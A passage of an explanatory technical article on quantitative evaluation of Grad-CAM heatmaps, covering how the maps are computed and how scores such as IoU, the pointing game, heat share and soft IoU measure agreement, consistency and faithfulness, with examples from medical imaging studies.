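# Quantitative Grad-CAM: scoring how consistently a saliency map highlights the features a classifier relies on

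## What does Grad-CAM compute, and why turn its heatmaps into numbers?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a particular class, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method. It produces a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a grid of numbers over the image, with higher numbers where the method assigns more importance. Most people who use it overlay the map on the image in colour and inspect it by eye.

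"Quantitative Grad-CAM" here means any score computed from Grad-CAM maps over a set of images. No single standard metric has that name. Researchers have computed several kinds of score, which measure different things.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional neural network slides small filters, which are grids of learned weights, across an image. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the output is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The outputs of one filter, arranged by position, form a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to those feature maps, and so on. Early filters respond to edges and colours, and late ones to things like fur, wheels or the outline of a heart on an X-ray.

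The last part of the network combines the final feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Grad-CAM normally works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise because its filters respond to meaningful object parts and its feature maps still record where those parts are. The fully connected layers after it lose that spatial information, and they found that maps from shallower layers separate the classes less well. However, the last layer's maps have low resolution. In VGG-16, the image classifier used in many of their tests, they measure 14 by 14 cells. For an input 224 pixels wide, each cell represents a block of 16 by 16 pixels, though its value depends on a wider area.

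### The computation

The score of class $c$ before the softmax is $y^c$, and the value of feature map $k$ in the cell at row $i$, column $j$ is $A^k_{ij}$. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the class score rises as that value alone increases slightly. One backward pass computes this gradient for every cell of every feature map.

Grad-CAM then averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which gives that map a single weight:

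$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero. This last operation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU because the heatmap is meant to show evidence for the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that cells with negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture.

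To display the map, software enlarges the small grid to the size of the image and scales its values to run from 0 to 1. The enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which blends the four nearest cells at each new pixel. The usual scaling formula, given by Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, subtracts the map's minimum from every value, then divides the result by the maximum minus the minimum.

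A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of four cells each, and averaging the gradients has given them weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} - 0.25\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&-0.5\\0&-0.5\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{scale}}\; \begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

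The finished overlay would glow in the top left and fade towards the other three corners.

Several of these steps discard information. The ReLU erased the right-hand column, which counted against the class. Averaging gives the same weight of 0.5 whether the gradient is 0.5 in all four cells or 2 in one cell and 0 in the rest, so it can put heat in the wrong place. Scaling removes the strength of the evidence. If the first feature map had held 0.04 in its corner instead of 4, the map after the ReLU would have held 0.02 instead of 2, and the scaled heatmap would have been identical. If a map has no positive cells, the scaling formula divides zero by zero, and anyone who averages over a dataset has to decide what to do with such images.

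How literally you can take the numbers depends on the network. Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that average each final feature map and feed the averages straight into the class scores. In those networks, the CAM map is an exact breakdown of the class score because its cells average to that score, apart from any constant term. Grad-CAM produces the same map there, except for the ReLU and a constant factor that scaling removes. In networks like VGG-16, which have further nonlinear layers after the feature maps, the weights describe only the slope of the score at the given image, so they may not predict the effects of a large change to it.

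### How Selvaraju and colleagues tested it

The first tests of Grad-CAM were already quantitative. To test localisation, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of each map's maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch and compared it with the boxes that people had drawn for the ImageNet competition. With VGG-16, the top prediction failed the test on 56.51% of images for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. The comparison slightly favours Grad-CAM, because the competition's rules count a wrong class as a failure regardless of the box, and the CAM network, which needs a modified architecture, misclassified more images (33.40% against 30.38%). Calculated from these figures, the failure rate among correctly classified images alone was about 37.5% for Grad-CAM and about 35.7% for CAM. Grad-CAM's practical advantage was that it didn't require altering or retraining the classifier.

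Another test checked whether the hottest point of each map fell on the right object. It also counted a weak map as correct when the predicted object was absent. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, and c-MWP, an earlier technique, scored 60.30%.

The human studies used a sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap by a fine-grained map of pixel gradients. Forty-three online workers saw visualisations made for one of two objects in a picture and had to name that object. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with the pixel gradients alone. Another 54 workers compared visualisations from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had predicted correctly. They rated VGG-16 more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to +2 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with the pixel gradients alone. These results are evidence that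 the visualisations help people, but only indirectly support plain Grad-CAM.

A final test came closer to measuring what the network depends on. The researchers covered patches of an image one at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting ranking of patches with the heatmap's. Over 2,510 images, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for the pixel gradients, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model than the other methods. The scores support that ranking, but a correlation of 0.254 is still weak.

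### Where it stands in 2026

Grad-CAM is now routine, ten years after its introduction. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) count Grad-CAM and related methods among the most widely used visual explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) lists Grad-CAM as common in research on tissue images but warns that it may highlight background or imaging artefacts. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) attribute its dominance in medical imaging more generally to historical convention.

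Grad-CAM has also spread to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and lack the convolutional feature maps the method was designed to use. Wall and colleagues searched three publication sources in April 2026, screened about 550 papers and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. This count covers only part of the Grad-CAM literature, because it excludes other kinds of network and papers published before 2021.

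Many papers that use Grad-CAM give it only a figure and a sentence or two. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) shows a map for one correctly classified leaf and describes it as an illustration, not a measurement. Other papers draw stronger conclusions from their maps. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) presents Grad-CAM maps for a chest X-ray classifier and, from a visual reading of them, reports "clinically consistent attention patterns" in every disease group.

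### Why a handful of maps misleads

Inspecting heatmaps can reveal real problems. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctor pictures in the training data showed men while 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, keeping the class sizes the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps only suggested that the network relied on gender. Counting the training images and retraining the network supported that hypothesis, but many papers present heatmaps without any such follow-up.

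Authors choose which maps to print, and convincing ones make better figures. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only anecdotal examples. Authors also choose how to compute each map. For one picture and one standard vision transformer, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM-style maps, depending on the layer, the features and the weighting. Some concentrate on the object, while others highlight almost everything except the object. An author may pick the most persuasive map without realizing that they made a choice.

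Viewers' expectations also affect how they read a heatmap. Someone who knows that the picture shows a dog will accept heat on the dog as the reason for the answer "dog". Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that has no connection to the classifier. The outlines look like an explanation because the viewer already has one in mind. An odd-looking map is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the classifier or in the method that drew the map, and the viewer cannot tell which by looking.

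A few example heatmaps cannot show how often a pattern occurs. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* shows two pneumonia heatmaps, one with some heat outside the lungs. It reports that only a few images had heat outside the chest and concludes that the marks there were not decisive. "A few" could mean 1% or 10%. Even an exact count would not show whether the marks were decisive, because it would describe where the heat fell, not what happens to the prediction when the marks are removed.

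Some Grad-CAM failures are very hard to see one image at a time. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a network that classifies defect patterns on silicon wafers with 95% to 96% accuracy. The network's Grad-CAM maps showed almost the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes. Each map could look like a plausible explanation when laid over a wafer, and the researchers saw the similarity clearly only when they removed the wafer images and compared the heatmaps side by side. A score that compares maps across classes would have detected this problem automatically.

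### Three questions that one number can blur

Most scores over a dataset have the same skeleton. For each of $N$ images, take the heatmap $H_n$, compare it with some reference $R_n$ by a rule $s$, and average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s(H_n, R_n)$$

The score's meaning depends mostly on the reference $R_n$. If $R_n$ is a region that people marked as relevant, the score measures mask agreement. If $R_n$ is another heatmap, from an altered copy of the image, a different image of the same class or a different model, the score measures consistency. If $R_n$ records how changing parts of the image affects the classifier's output, the score attempts to measure faithfulness, meaning how well the map reflects what the model relies on. A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the classifier's output.

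Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, make the same distinctions for medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability*. They call mask agreement "plausibility" and faithfulness "fidelity", and they reserve "consistency" for how stable a map is under small variations in the input, such as noise or a slight rotation. They insist on measuring plausibility and fidelity separately, because a map that highlights patient information in the background of a scan would match a tumour mask badly but could still show correctly what a flawed classifier relies on.

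Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found something close to that case when they studied pneumonia detection on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two collections combined. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A network trained to recognise the hospital identified it correctly in more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. CAM-style maps highlighted the laterality labels, which mark left and right on the film, as influential, although many other parts of the image also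 indicated the hospital.

The pneumonia networks seem to have exploited this. One trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers made pneumonia ten times more common in one hospital's training images than in the other's, results improved on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

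Suppose a classifier relies entirely on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and radiologists have marked the lungs as the relevant region. Mask agreement here means that the heatmap highlights areas inside the lungs, and consistency means that it highlights the same place from one patient to the next.

| What the classifier relies on | Where the heat falls | Mask agreement | Consistency | Faithfulness |
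|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corner label | On the label | Low | High | High |
| The corner label | On the same part of the lungs every time | High | High | Low |
| The diseased patch, wherever it lies | On the diseased patch | High | Low | High |

In the top row, the map correctly reveals a bad classifier, but a developer who scores explanations by mask agreement would give it a low score. Lago and colleagues recommend testing consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and bringing in medical experts only for methods that pass all three. A developer who followed that order mechanically would discard this informative map at the second step. In the bottom row, the classifier is sound and the map is accurate, but the consistency score is poor because pneumonia does not always appear in the same place.

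The middle row is the dangerous case because its scores for mask agreement and consistency are both high despite the fault. Nothing in the heatmaps or the radiologists' marks would distinguish it from a good classifier with good maps. To detect the fault, someone has to cover the label, or swap it for another hospital's, and see whether the prediction changes.

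## How often do the highlighted regions match the features the classifier should use?

There are several ways to score mask agreement, and one heatmap can do well by one score and badly by another.

### Four scores for one heatmap

Suppose a heatmap has 16 cells, and someone has marked the four in the middle, shown in bold:

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{2}&0\\0&\mathbf{2}&\mathbf{0}&0\\0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

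Intersection over union (IoU) compares two sets of cells, so the heatmap first needs a threshold. If a cell counts as highlighted when it holds at least 30% of the maximum, six cells qualify, and three of them lie in the marked region. With $H$ for the highlighted cells and $M$ for the marked ones:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cup M|} = \frac{3}{6+4-3} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical regions.

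The pointing game uses only the hottest cell. Here that cell has a value of 3 and lies inside the marked region, so the heatmap passes. Over a dataset, the score is the fraction of heatmaps that pass, which medical papers often call the hit rate.

Heat share is the heat inside the region divided by all the heat in the map. The marked cells hold 7 of the 10 units, so the share is 0.7. Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024), in *BackMix*, call the dataset average of this share %E, for "energy percentage". They pair it with %F, or "focus percentage", which counts only the pixels above 0.5 on the scaled map and gives the fraction of them inside the region. With $z_p$ for the heat at pixel $p$ and $N$ for the number of images:

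$$\%E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_{p\in M_n} z_p}{\sum_{p} z_p} \qquad\qquad \%F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|H_n\cap M_n|}{|H_n|}$$

The Tversky index is an adjustable relative of IoU, which Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi, in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, applied to Grad-CAM:

$$T = \frac{|H\cap M|}{|H\cap M| + \alpha\,|H\setminus M| + \beta\,|M\setminus H|}$$

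The weight $\alpha$ penalises highlighted cells outside the region, and $\beta$ penalises marked cells that the heatmap missed. Setting both to 1 gives IoU. The example has three cells of the first kind and one of the second, so $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ give 0.54, while the reverse gives 0.68. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two sets, but the explanation and the results fit the version above.)

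### What moves the scores

The next table scores the same 16-cell heatmap with different thresholds and marked regions. The heatmap passes the pointing game in every row.

| Marked region | Threshold (share of maximum) | IoU | Share of highlighted cells inside | Heat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 4 cells | 30% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Middle 4 cells | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Middle 4 cells | 80% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
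| Top-left 9 cells | 30% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-left 9 cells | 50% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hottest cell only | 30% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Hottest cell only | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Changing only the threshold can triple IoU or halve it, and the best threshold depends on the size of the region. The pointing game and heat share don't have this problem because they use no threshold, but the pointing game depends only on the hottest cell. If one of the outside cells held 3.1 instead of 1, the heatmap would fail the pointing game, while its heat share would drop only from 0.70 to 0.58.

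Larger regions also make some scores easier to achieve by chance. A uniform heatmap has a heat share equal to the region's share of the image, which is 0.25 for the four middle cells and 0.56 for the nine cells. A randomly chosen point passes the pointing game with the same probability. A 60% pass rate would therefore be much further above chance for a small tumour than for a dog that fills half the picture.

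The coarse grid behind Grad-CAM limits IoU for small regions. If a tumour covers a quarter of one cell, highlighting exactly that cell gives an IoU of 0.25, before any smoothing.

Colombo and colleagues avoid choosing a single threshold by computing the Tversky index at many thresholds, in steps of 0.05, and taking the area under the resulting curve. They compared five networks on 300 photographs that all five had classified correctly. Which network scored highest depended on the index's weights. When the index mainly penalised highlighting outside the object's outline, MobileNet scored highest with 0.51, and InceptionV3 scored 0.44. When it mainly penalised missed parts of the object, InceptionV3 scored highest with 0.52, and MobileNet scored 0.46.

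### Explanation Alignment

Researchers had mostly used these scores to study single images or compare heatmap methods. *Explanation Alignment* (Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, 2024) proposed averaging each image's score, either its IoU or its pointing-game result, over a whole dataset and reporting the average next to accuracy, as a measure of how often a classifier is right for the right reasons.

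Their first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added a small coloured square to the top-left corner of every image and trained two networks, one on images where the colour always matched the digit and one on images where it was random. The network trained on matching colours was 99.6% accurate on new images with the same pattern, but only 46.1% accurate once the colours were random, so it relied on the square. The other network reached 98.1% on both sets of images.

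The heatmaps were consistent with this result. For the network that relied on colour, the peak fell on the digit in 4.8% of images and on the square in 93.7%. For the network trained on random colours, the figures were 69.9% and 0%. This test used plain pixel gradients instead of Grad-CAM, so it supports the idea of averaging but provides little evidence about Grad-CAM itself. It also shows that a sound classifier can score well below 1. The network trained on random colours could learn nothing from the square, yet the peak missed the digit in about 30% of images, and its heatmaps had a mean IoU with the digit of only 0.294.

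The second test did use Grad-CAM. Bang and colleagues trained networks to detect smiles in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. In the biased training set, images that paired black hair with smiling or blond hair with not smiling outnumbered the other two combinations 100 to 1. The network trained on this set was 93.6% accurate on test images with a milder version of the same bias and 66.2% accurate on a balanced test set. Its accuracy on the two rare combinations was 15.0% and 47.0%. A network trained on balanced data was 91.8% accurate on the biased test set and 92.4% accurate on the balanced one.

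The researchers then compared the heatmaps with a region around the mouth. The peak was on the mouth in 26.3% of images for the unbiased network and 0% for the biased one, and mean IoU was 0.175 and 0.005 respectively. Bang and colleagues argue that the score can reveal a bias nobody had suspected, whereas comparing subgroups requires someone to think of hair colour first. This is an advantage, but the bias is easier to see when both networks are available to compare. A developer with only the unbiased network would see the peak miss the mouth in 73.7% of images and might well conclude that the network was faulty.

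The problem is worse in a third experiment. The researchers trained three copies of the smile detector on balanced data and compared their Grad-CAM maps with separate masks for parts of the face. The table gives the share of images in which the map's peak fell on each part.

| Network | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
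| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Accuracy would not have revealed these differences. But a low score for one region is weak evidence of bias. Network B learned from balanced data, yet its mouth score is almost as low as the biased network's. The two experiments used different masks, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Bang and colleagues recommend scoring against every region that a person might reasonably use. All three networks score above 99% for skin, which the researchers attribute to the region's size.

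They also suggest that a developer who expects people in face masks could choose a network that relies less on the mouth. The heatmaps alone can't justify that choice, because nobody tested whether network B still worked with the mouths covered, and a face mask would usually hide the nose as well.

Bang and colleagues scored 195 ImageNet classifiers by comparing their heatmaps with the dataset's boxes around objects. They used pixel gradients for all 195 and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers. The IoU and pointing-game scores ranked the classifiers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.902. The choice of heatmap method mattered much more than the choice of score. Mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with pixel gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so only scores from the same method are comparable.

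Some less accurate classifiers scored higher than more accurate ones. One small network with 63% accuracy had a pointing-game score of 0.78 with pixel gradients, while a much larger one with 85% accuracy scored 0.45. The researchers suggest that large boxes probably helped the small network, whose heatmaps were less focused.

The researchers tested whether classifiers with higher alignment scores adapt better to new tasks, as they might if high scores meant they had learned the features people use. They gave each classifier one labelled example per class from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and found no correlation between alignment scores and performance. They suggest that either alignment does not predict how well a classifier generalises, or CIFAR-100 images, which usually show a single object, are too simple to require alignment.

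### Heat share in heart scans

Heart ultrasound gives a more practical test of generalisation. The scan fills a wedge-shaped sector, and the black area around it may contain text and measurements that vary with the machine and the operator. Bransby and colleagues trained networks to identify which view of the heart an image shows. Their training method, BackMix, pastes a sector onto the background of another image, so the background no longer predicts the view.

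Eight training methods were compared on images from the hospital that supplied the training data and on images from 18 other sites. Four of them are enough to show the pattern. CutMix mixes pairs of training images, and SMA trains the network, without masks, to separate objects from backgrounds.

| Training method | Accuracy, same hospital | Heat share (%E), same hospital | Accuracy, other sites | Heat share (%E), other sites |
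|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.7% | 77.9% | 88.7% | 79.5% |
| BackMix | 96.9% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 85.6% |
| CutMix | 97.9% | 70.3% | 89.1% | 73.2% |
| SMA | 97.2% | 82.8% | 88.0% | 81.9% |

BackMix raised the heat share and improved accuracy at the other sites by 3.7 percentage points, but slightly reduced accuracy on the original hospital's images. Bransby and colleagues expected this drop because the network had lost a shortcut that worked there. The link between heat share and accuracy was less clear for the other methods. CutMix had the lowest heat share of the eight methods, yet it was slightly more accurate than standard training on both sets of images. SMA raised the heat share but was slightly less accurate at the other sites.

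Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between heat share and accuracy was about −0.65 at the original hospital and 0.68 elsewhere. You would expect this if heat outside the sector often reflected a shortcut, but eight methods are too few to rule out chance. Accuracy elsewhere improved after the researchers made the background useless. This is the best evidence that the standard network used the background, which the heatmaps alone would not have established.

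The %F scores look much more reassuring than the heat shares. The standard network scored 92.3% on the original hospital's images, compared with a heat share of 77.9%, because %F doesn't count the weaker heat that spreads beyond the sector. Some of that spread may come from the maps' low resolution. If the maps used the last convolutional layer, as is usual, this network would produce a map of only 4 by 4 cells for each 112-pixel image, and enlarging such a map blurs heat across the sector's edge.

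### When the right parts are known exactly

Later work addressed some weaknesses of these comparisons. For example, Attention-IoU drops the threshold, and *CAMBench-QR* (Chakraborty, Dasgupta and Chaurasia, 2025) removes the doubt about where each part of the object is. Chakraborty and colleagues generated QR codes, which have three large corner squares called finder patterns and alternating lines called timing patterns, and recorded the exact pixels of each part. The networks they trained distinguished QR codes from look-alikes such as checkerboards with almost perfect accuracy.

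The researchers measured the share of each heatmap's heat that fell on the finder patterns, on the timing patterns and outside the code. They scored three methods related to Grad-CAM, but not Grad-CAM itself. On a ResNet-50 with only its final layer trained for the task, 26.5% of XGrad-CAM's heat fell on the finder patterns and 6.1% fell outside the code. For EigenGrad-CAM, the shares were 13.5% and 0.4%. The formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, so a completely blank heatmap would score 0% outside the code, which is a perfect score for avoiding the background.

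The most useful test checked whether the share of heat on a pattern predicts that pattern's influence on the network's QR score. The researchers covered the finder or timing patterns and recorded how far the score fell. If heat share were a good guide, the score would fall furthest in images with the most heat on the covered part. The rank correlations ranged from only 0.16 to 0.33. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that their measures align with causal influence, but the alignment is weak, since heat share explains only a small part of the variation.

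The correlations may be weak even if the heatmaps are accurate, because QR codes resemble one another, so the heat share may not vary much, and a network might still recognise a code from its remaining parts. But the cleanest heatmaps were not the most informative. In the networks where only the final layer was trained, XGrad-CAM had the most heat outside the code and also the highest correlations for both parts.

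Training a network directly on a heatmap score can improve the score without making it a better guide to what the network uses. Bang and colleagues had suggested building alignment scores into training, and Chakraborty and colleagues did something similar by penalising heat outside the code. The penalty reduced that heat from 1.2% to 0.2% for EigenGrad-CAM on ResNet-50. They write that it also strengthened the link with causal influence, but five of their six correlations were lower than after the same training without the penalty, including one that fell from 0.268 to 0.159.

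### Comparisons with radiologists

In medicine, specialists mark the regions, and they don't always agree. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) also measured that disagreement in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same abnormalities as a human benchmark. The researchers compared seven heatmap methods with both. The figures here come from the July 2022 version of their preprint.

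Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its IoU averaged 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below. These comparisons covered only cases that the classifier had correctly identified, so wrong diagnoses do not explain the gap. The largest shortfall was for lung lesions, where IoU was 76.2% lower. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two conditions, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

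Accurate classification did not guarantee a good match. The classifier identified support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmaps' mean IoU for them was 0.163 and their hit rate was 0.357. Across the dataset, heatmaps did worse on small, elongated or irregular regions. Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to Grad-CAM's low resolution. Its 14 by 14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is roughly 143 pixels across.

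The radiologists' best mean IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart, so an IoU near 1 is not a realistic target. The researchers recommend also reporting the hit rate, because two specialists may point to the same abnormality but draw its edges differently. Although IoU and the pointing game ranked ImageNet classifiers similarly, they can disagree on a single image. In one X-ray, the heatmap's peak was a hit despite an IoU of 0.078, while in another example the chosen point missed even though the IoU was 0.682.

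Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) ran the pointing game on mammograms in *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*. Their classifier was 80% accurate on 748 women who were not in its training data, and it detected 69% of the cancers. Three radiologists had drawn boxes around the tumours. A peak counted as a hit if it fell inside a box or within 15 (presumably pixels) of it, on images 512 pixels wide. A larger tolerance raises the chance of a hit.

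Grad-CAM's peak hit the target in 41% of cases, Eigen-CAM's in 35% and Grad-CAM++'s in 30%, but the differences were not statistically significant. For only the cancers that the classifier found, the rates were 41%, 36% and 31%, so missed cancers explain almost none of the failures. The paper doesn't report how often a random point would hit the target, but tumours are usually small, so 41% may be far better than chance.

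Other studies report much higher scores. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM had a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing-game score of 0.91 against radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. The lesions, images and outlines all differ from those used for the mammogram classifier, so the higher scores don't show that the CT classifier relies more on the right features.

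Some studies still don't make such measurements. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that five judged their explanations only by eye. Seven measured them on their own data, two tested them on other datasets, and none measured the explanations' effect on radiologists' work.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

The main difficulty, according to Saporta and colleagues, is that the score measures a classifier and a heatmap method together, so a low score can have three causes. The classifier may use the wrong evidence and the heatmap may show this correctly, as heatmaps are meant to do. The classifier may be sound and the heatmap wrong, in which case a developer could reject a good model. Or both may be at fault. The researchers conclude that nobody should rely on heatmaps to judge whether a classifier uses the right part of an image.

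Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, which announced the study, cast doubt on the heatmaps. Cerekci and colleagues similarly conclude from their mammograms that the heatmap methods often fail to show how models reach decisions. Both conclusions may be right, but low agreement with the masks cannot establish either. The mammogram classifier could have reached some correct answers using tissue outside the boxes, in which case an accurate heatmap would have missed the tumour.

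*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier with a built-in explanation. The classifier splits each X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the results, so the map of patch scores, before optional smoothing, is an exact breakdown of its raw score. On the X-rays that Saporta's team had outlined, the peak of this map hit the marked region 48.5% of the time on average, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on a conventional network with almost the same diagnostic performance.

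The two figures come from different networks, so the gap between them does not measure Grad-CAM's error. However, even a map with such a direct link to the decision missed about half the time. Large patches may account for some of the misses, but inaccurate heatmaps probably do not fully explain the low scores on this dataset. The classifiers may often use evidence outside the radiologists' outlines.

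That evidence need not be a shortcut, because the marked region can be too narrow. When the unbiased smile detector's heatmaps missed the mouth, they often highlighted the cheeks and eyes, which also change when people smile. Bang and colleagues accept that any choice of region is subjective, and suggest marking the whole face or studying how people combine features. A wider region would include the cheeks and eyes, but heat almost anywhere on the face would then count as agreement.

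### What a high score can hide

A classifier can rely on a shortcut inside the marked region. Bang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises apples only by their red colour. Its heatmap would cover the apple and match the mask well, but the classifier would fail on green apples. They suggest this as one possible reason why some inaccurate classifiers had high alignment scores, and recommend always reporting accuracy as well.

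The same objection applies to the Tversky comparison. Colombo and colleagues wanted to find the network that relied most on the shapes of objects, so they scored heatmaps against hand-drawn outlines. Their score shows which network's heatmaps best cover the object, but a heatmap could cover it equally well if the network used colour, texture or anything else within the outline instead of shape.

A heatmap can also match the mask even though the classifier relies on something else. For example, the heatmap may highlight the lungs while the classifier bases its decision on a label in the corner of the image. Wienholt and colleagues consider such a map a poor explanation, even if it outlines the disease accurately.

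Bang and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps can be inconsistent or misleading, but argue that averaging over many images makes up for occasional mistakes. They suggest that later work could replace heatmaps with tests of what happens when the image changes. Averaging helps with random errors, but it cannot correct a method that makes the same error on every image, as with the wafer classifier whose Grad-CAM maps showed nearly the same blob for all nine classes. If that blob overlapped the marked region, the score would be misleading, and a larger dataset would only make it more precise.

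## Does the classifier look at the same thing from one image to the next?

Experts need time to mark the relevant region, and they may disagree about where it ends. Consistency scores don't require marked regions because they compare heatmaps with one another, either across images of one class or between an image and an altered copy of it.

People used to make such comparisons by eye. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants viewed several heatmaps of correctly classified birds from one class and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the maps focused on the same or similar parts of the bird. A person can see that two heatmaps both highlight the beak even if the birds face opposite ways. Automated scores usually compare positions in the frame instead, which causes many of their problems.

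### Overlap without a threshold

Soft IoU measures how far two heatmaps overlap without first deciding which cells count as highlighted. In each cell $p$, it takes the smaller of the two values and the larger of the two, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones:

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(H_a,H_b)=\frac{\sum_p \min\big(H_a(p),H_b(p)\big)}{\sum_p \max\big(H_a(p),H_b(p)\big)}$$

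Suppose a classifier has these heatmaps, of four cells each, for three images of one class:

$$H_1=(1,\;0.5,\;0,\;0)\qquad H_2=(0.5,\;1,\;0,\;0)\qquad H_3=(0,\;0,\;1,\;0.5)$$

For $H_1$ and $H_2$, the smaller values add up to 1 and the larger ones to 2, so their soft IoU is 0.5. $H_3$ overlaps with neither, so the other two pairs score 0. The mean over the three pairs is about 0.17.

The low mean does not show why the maps differ. $H_3$ has the same shape as $H_1$, moved two cells to the right. If the object is also two cells further right in the third image than in the first, the classifier may be using the same feature in both, but the pair still scores 0. Even a shift of one cell would lower the score from 1 to 0.2.

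Broad heatmaps have the opposite problem, because they overlap heavily even when their peaks are far apart. The maps (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 1) peak at opposite ends but have a soft IoU of 0.89. A method that spreads heat over most of the image can therefore score as more consistent than one that concentrates it, even on the same classifier.

### The C-Score

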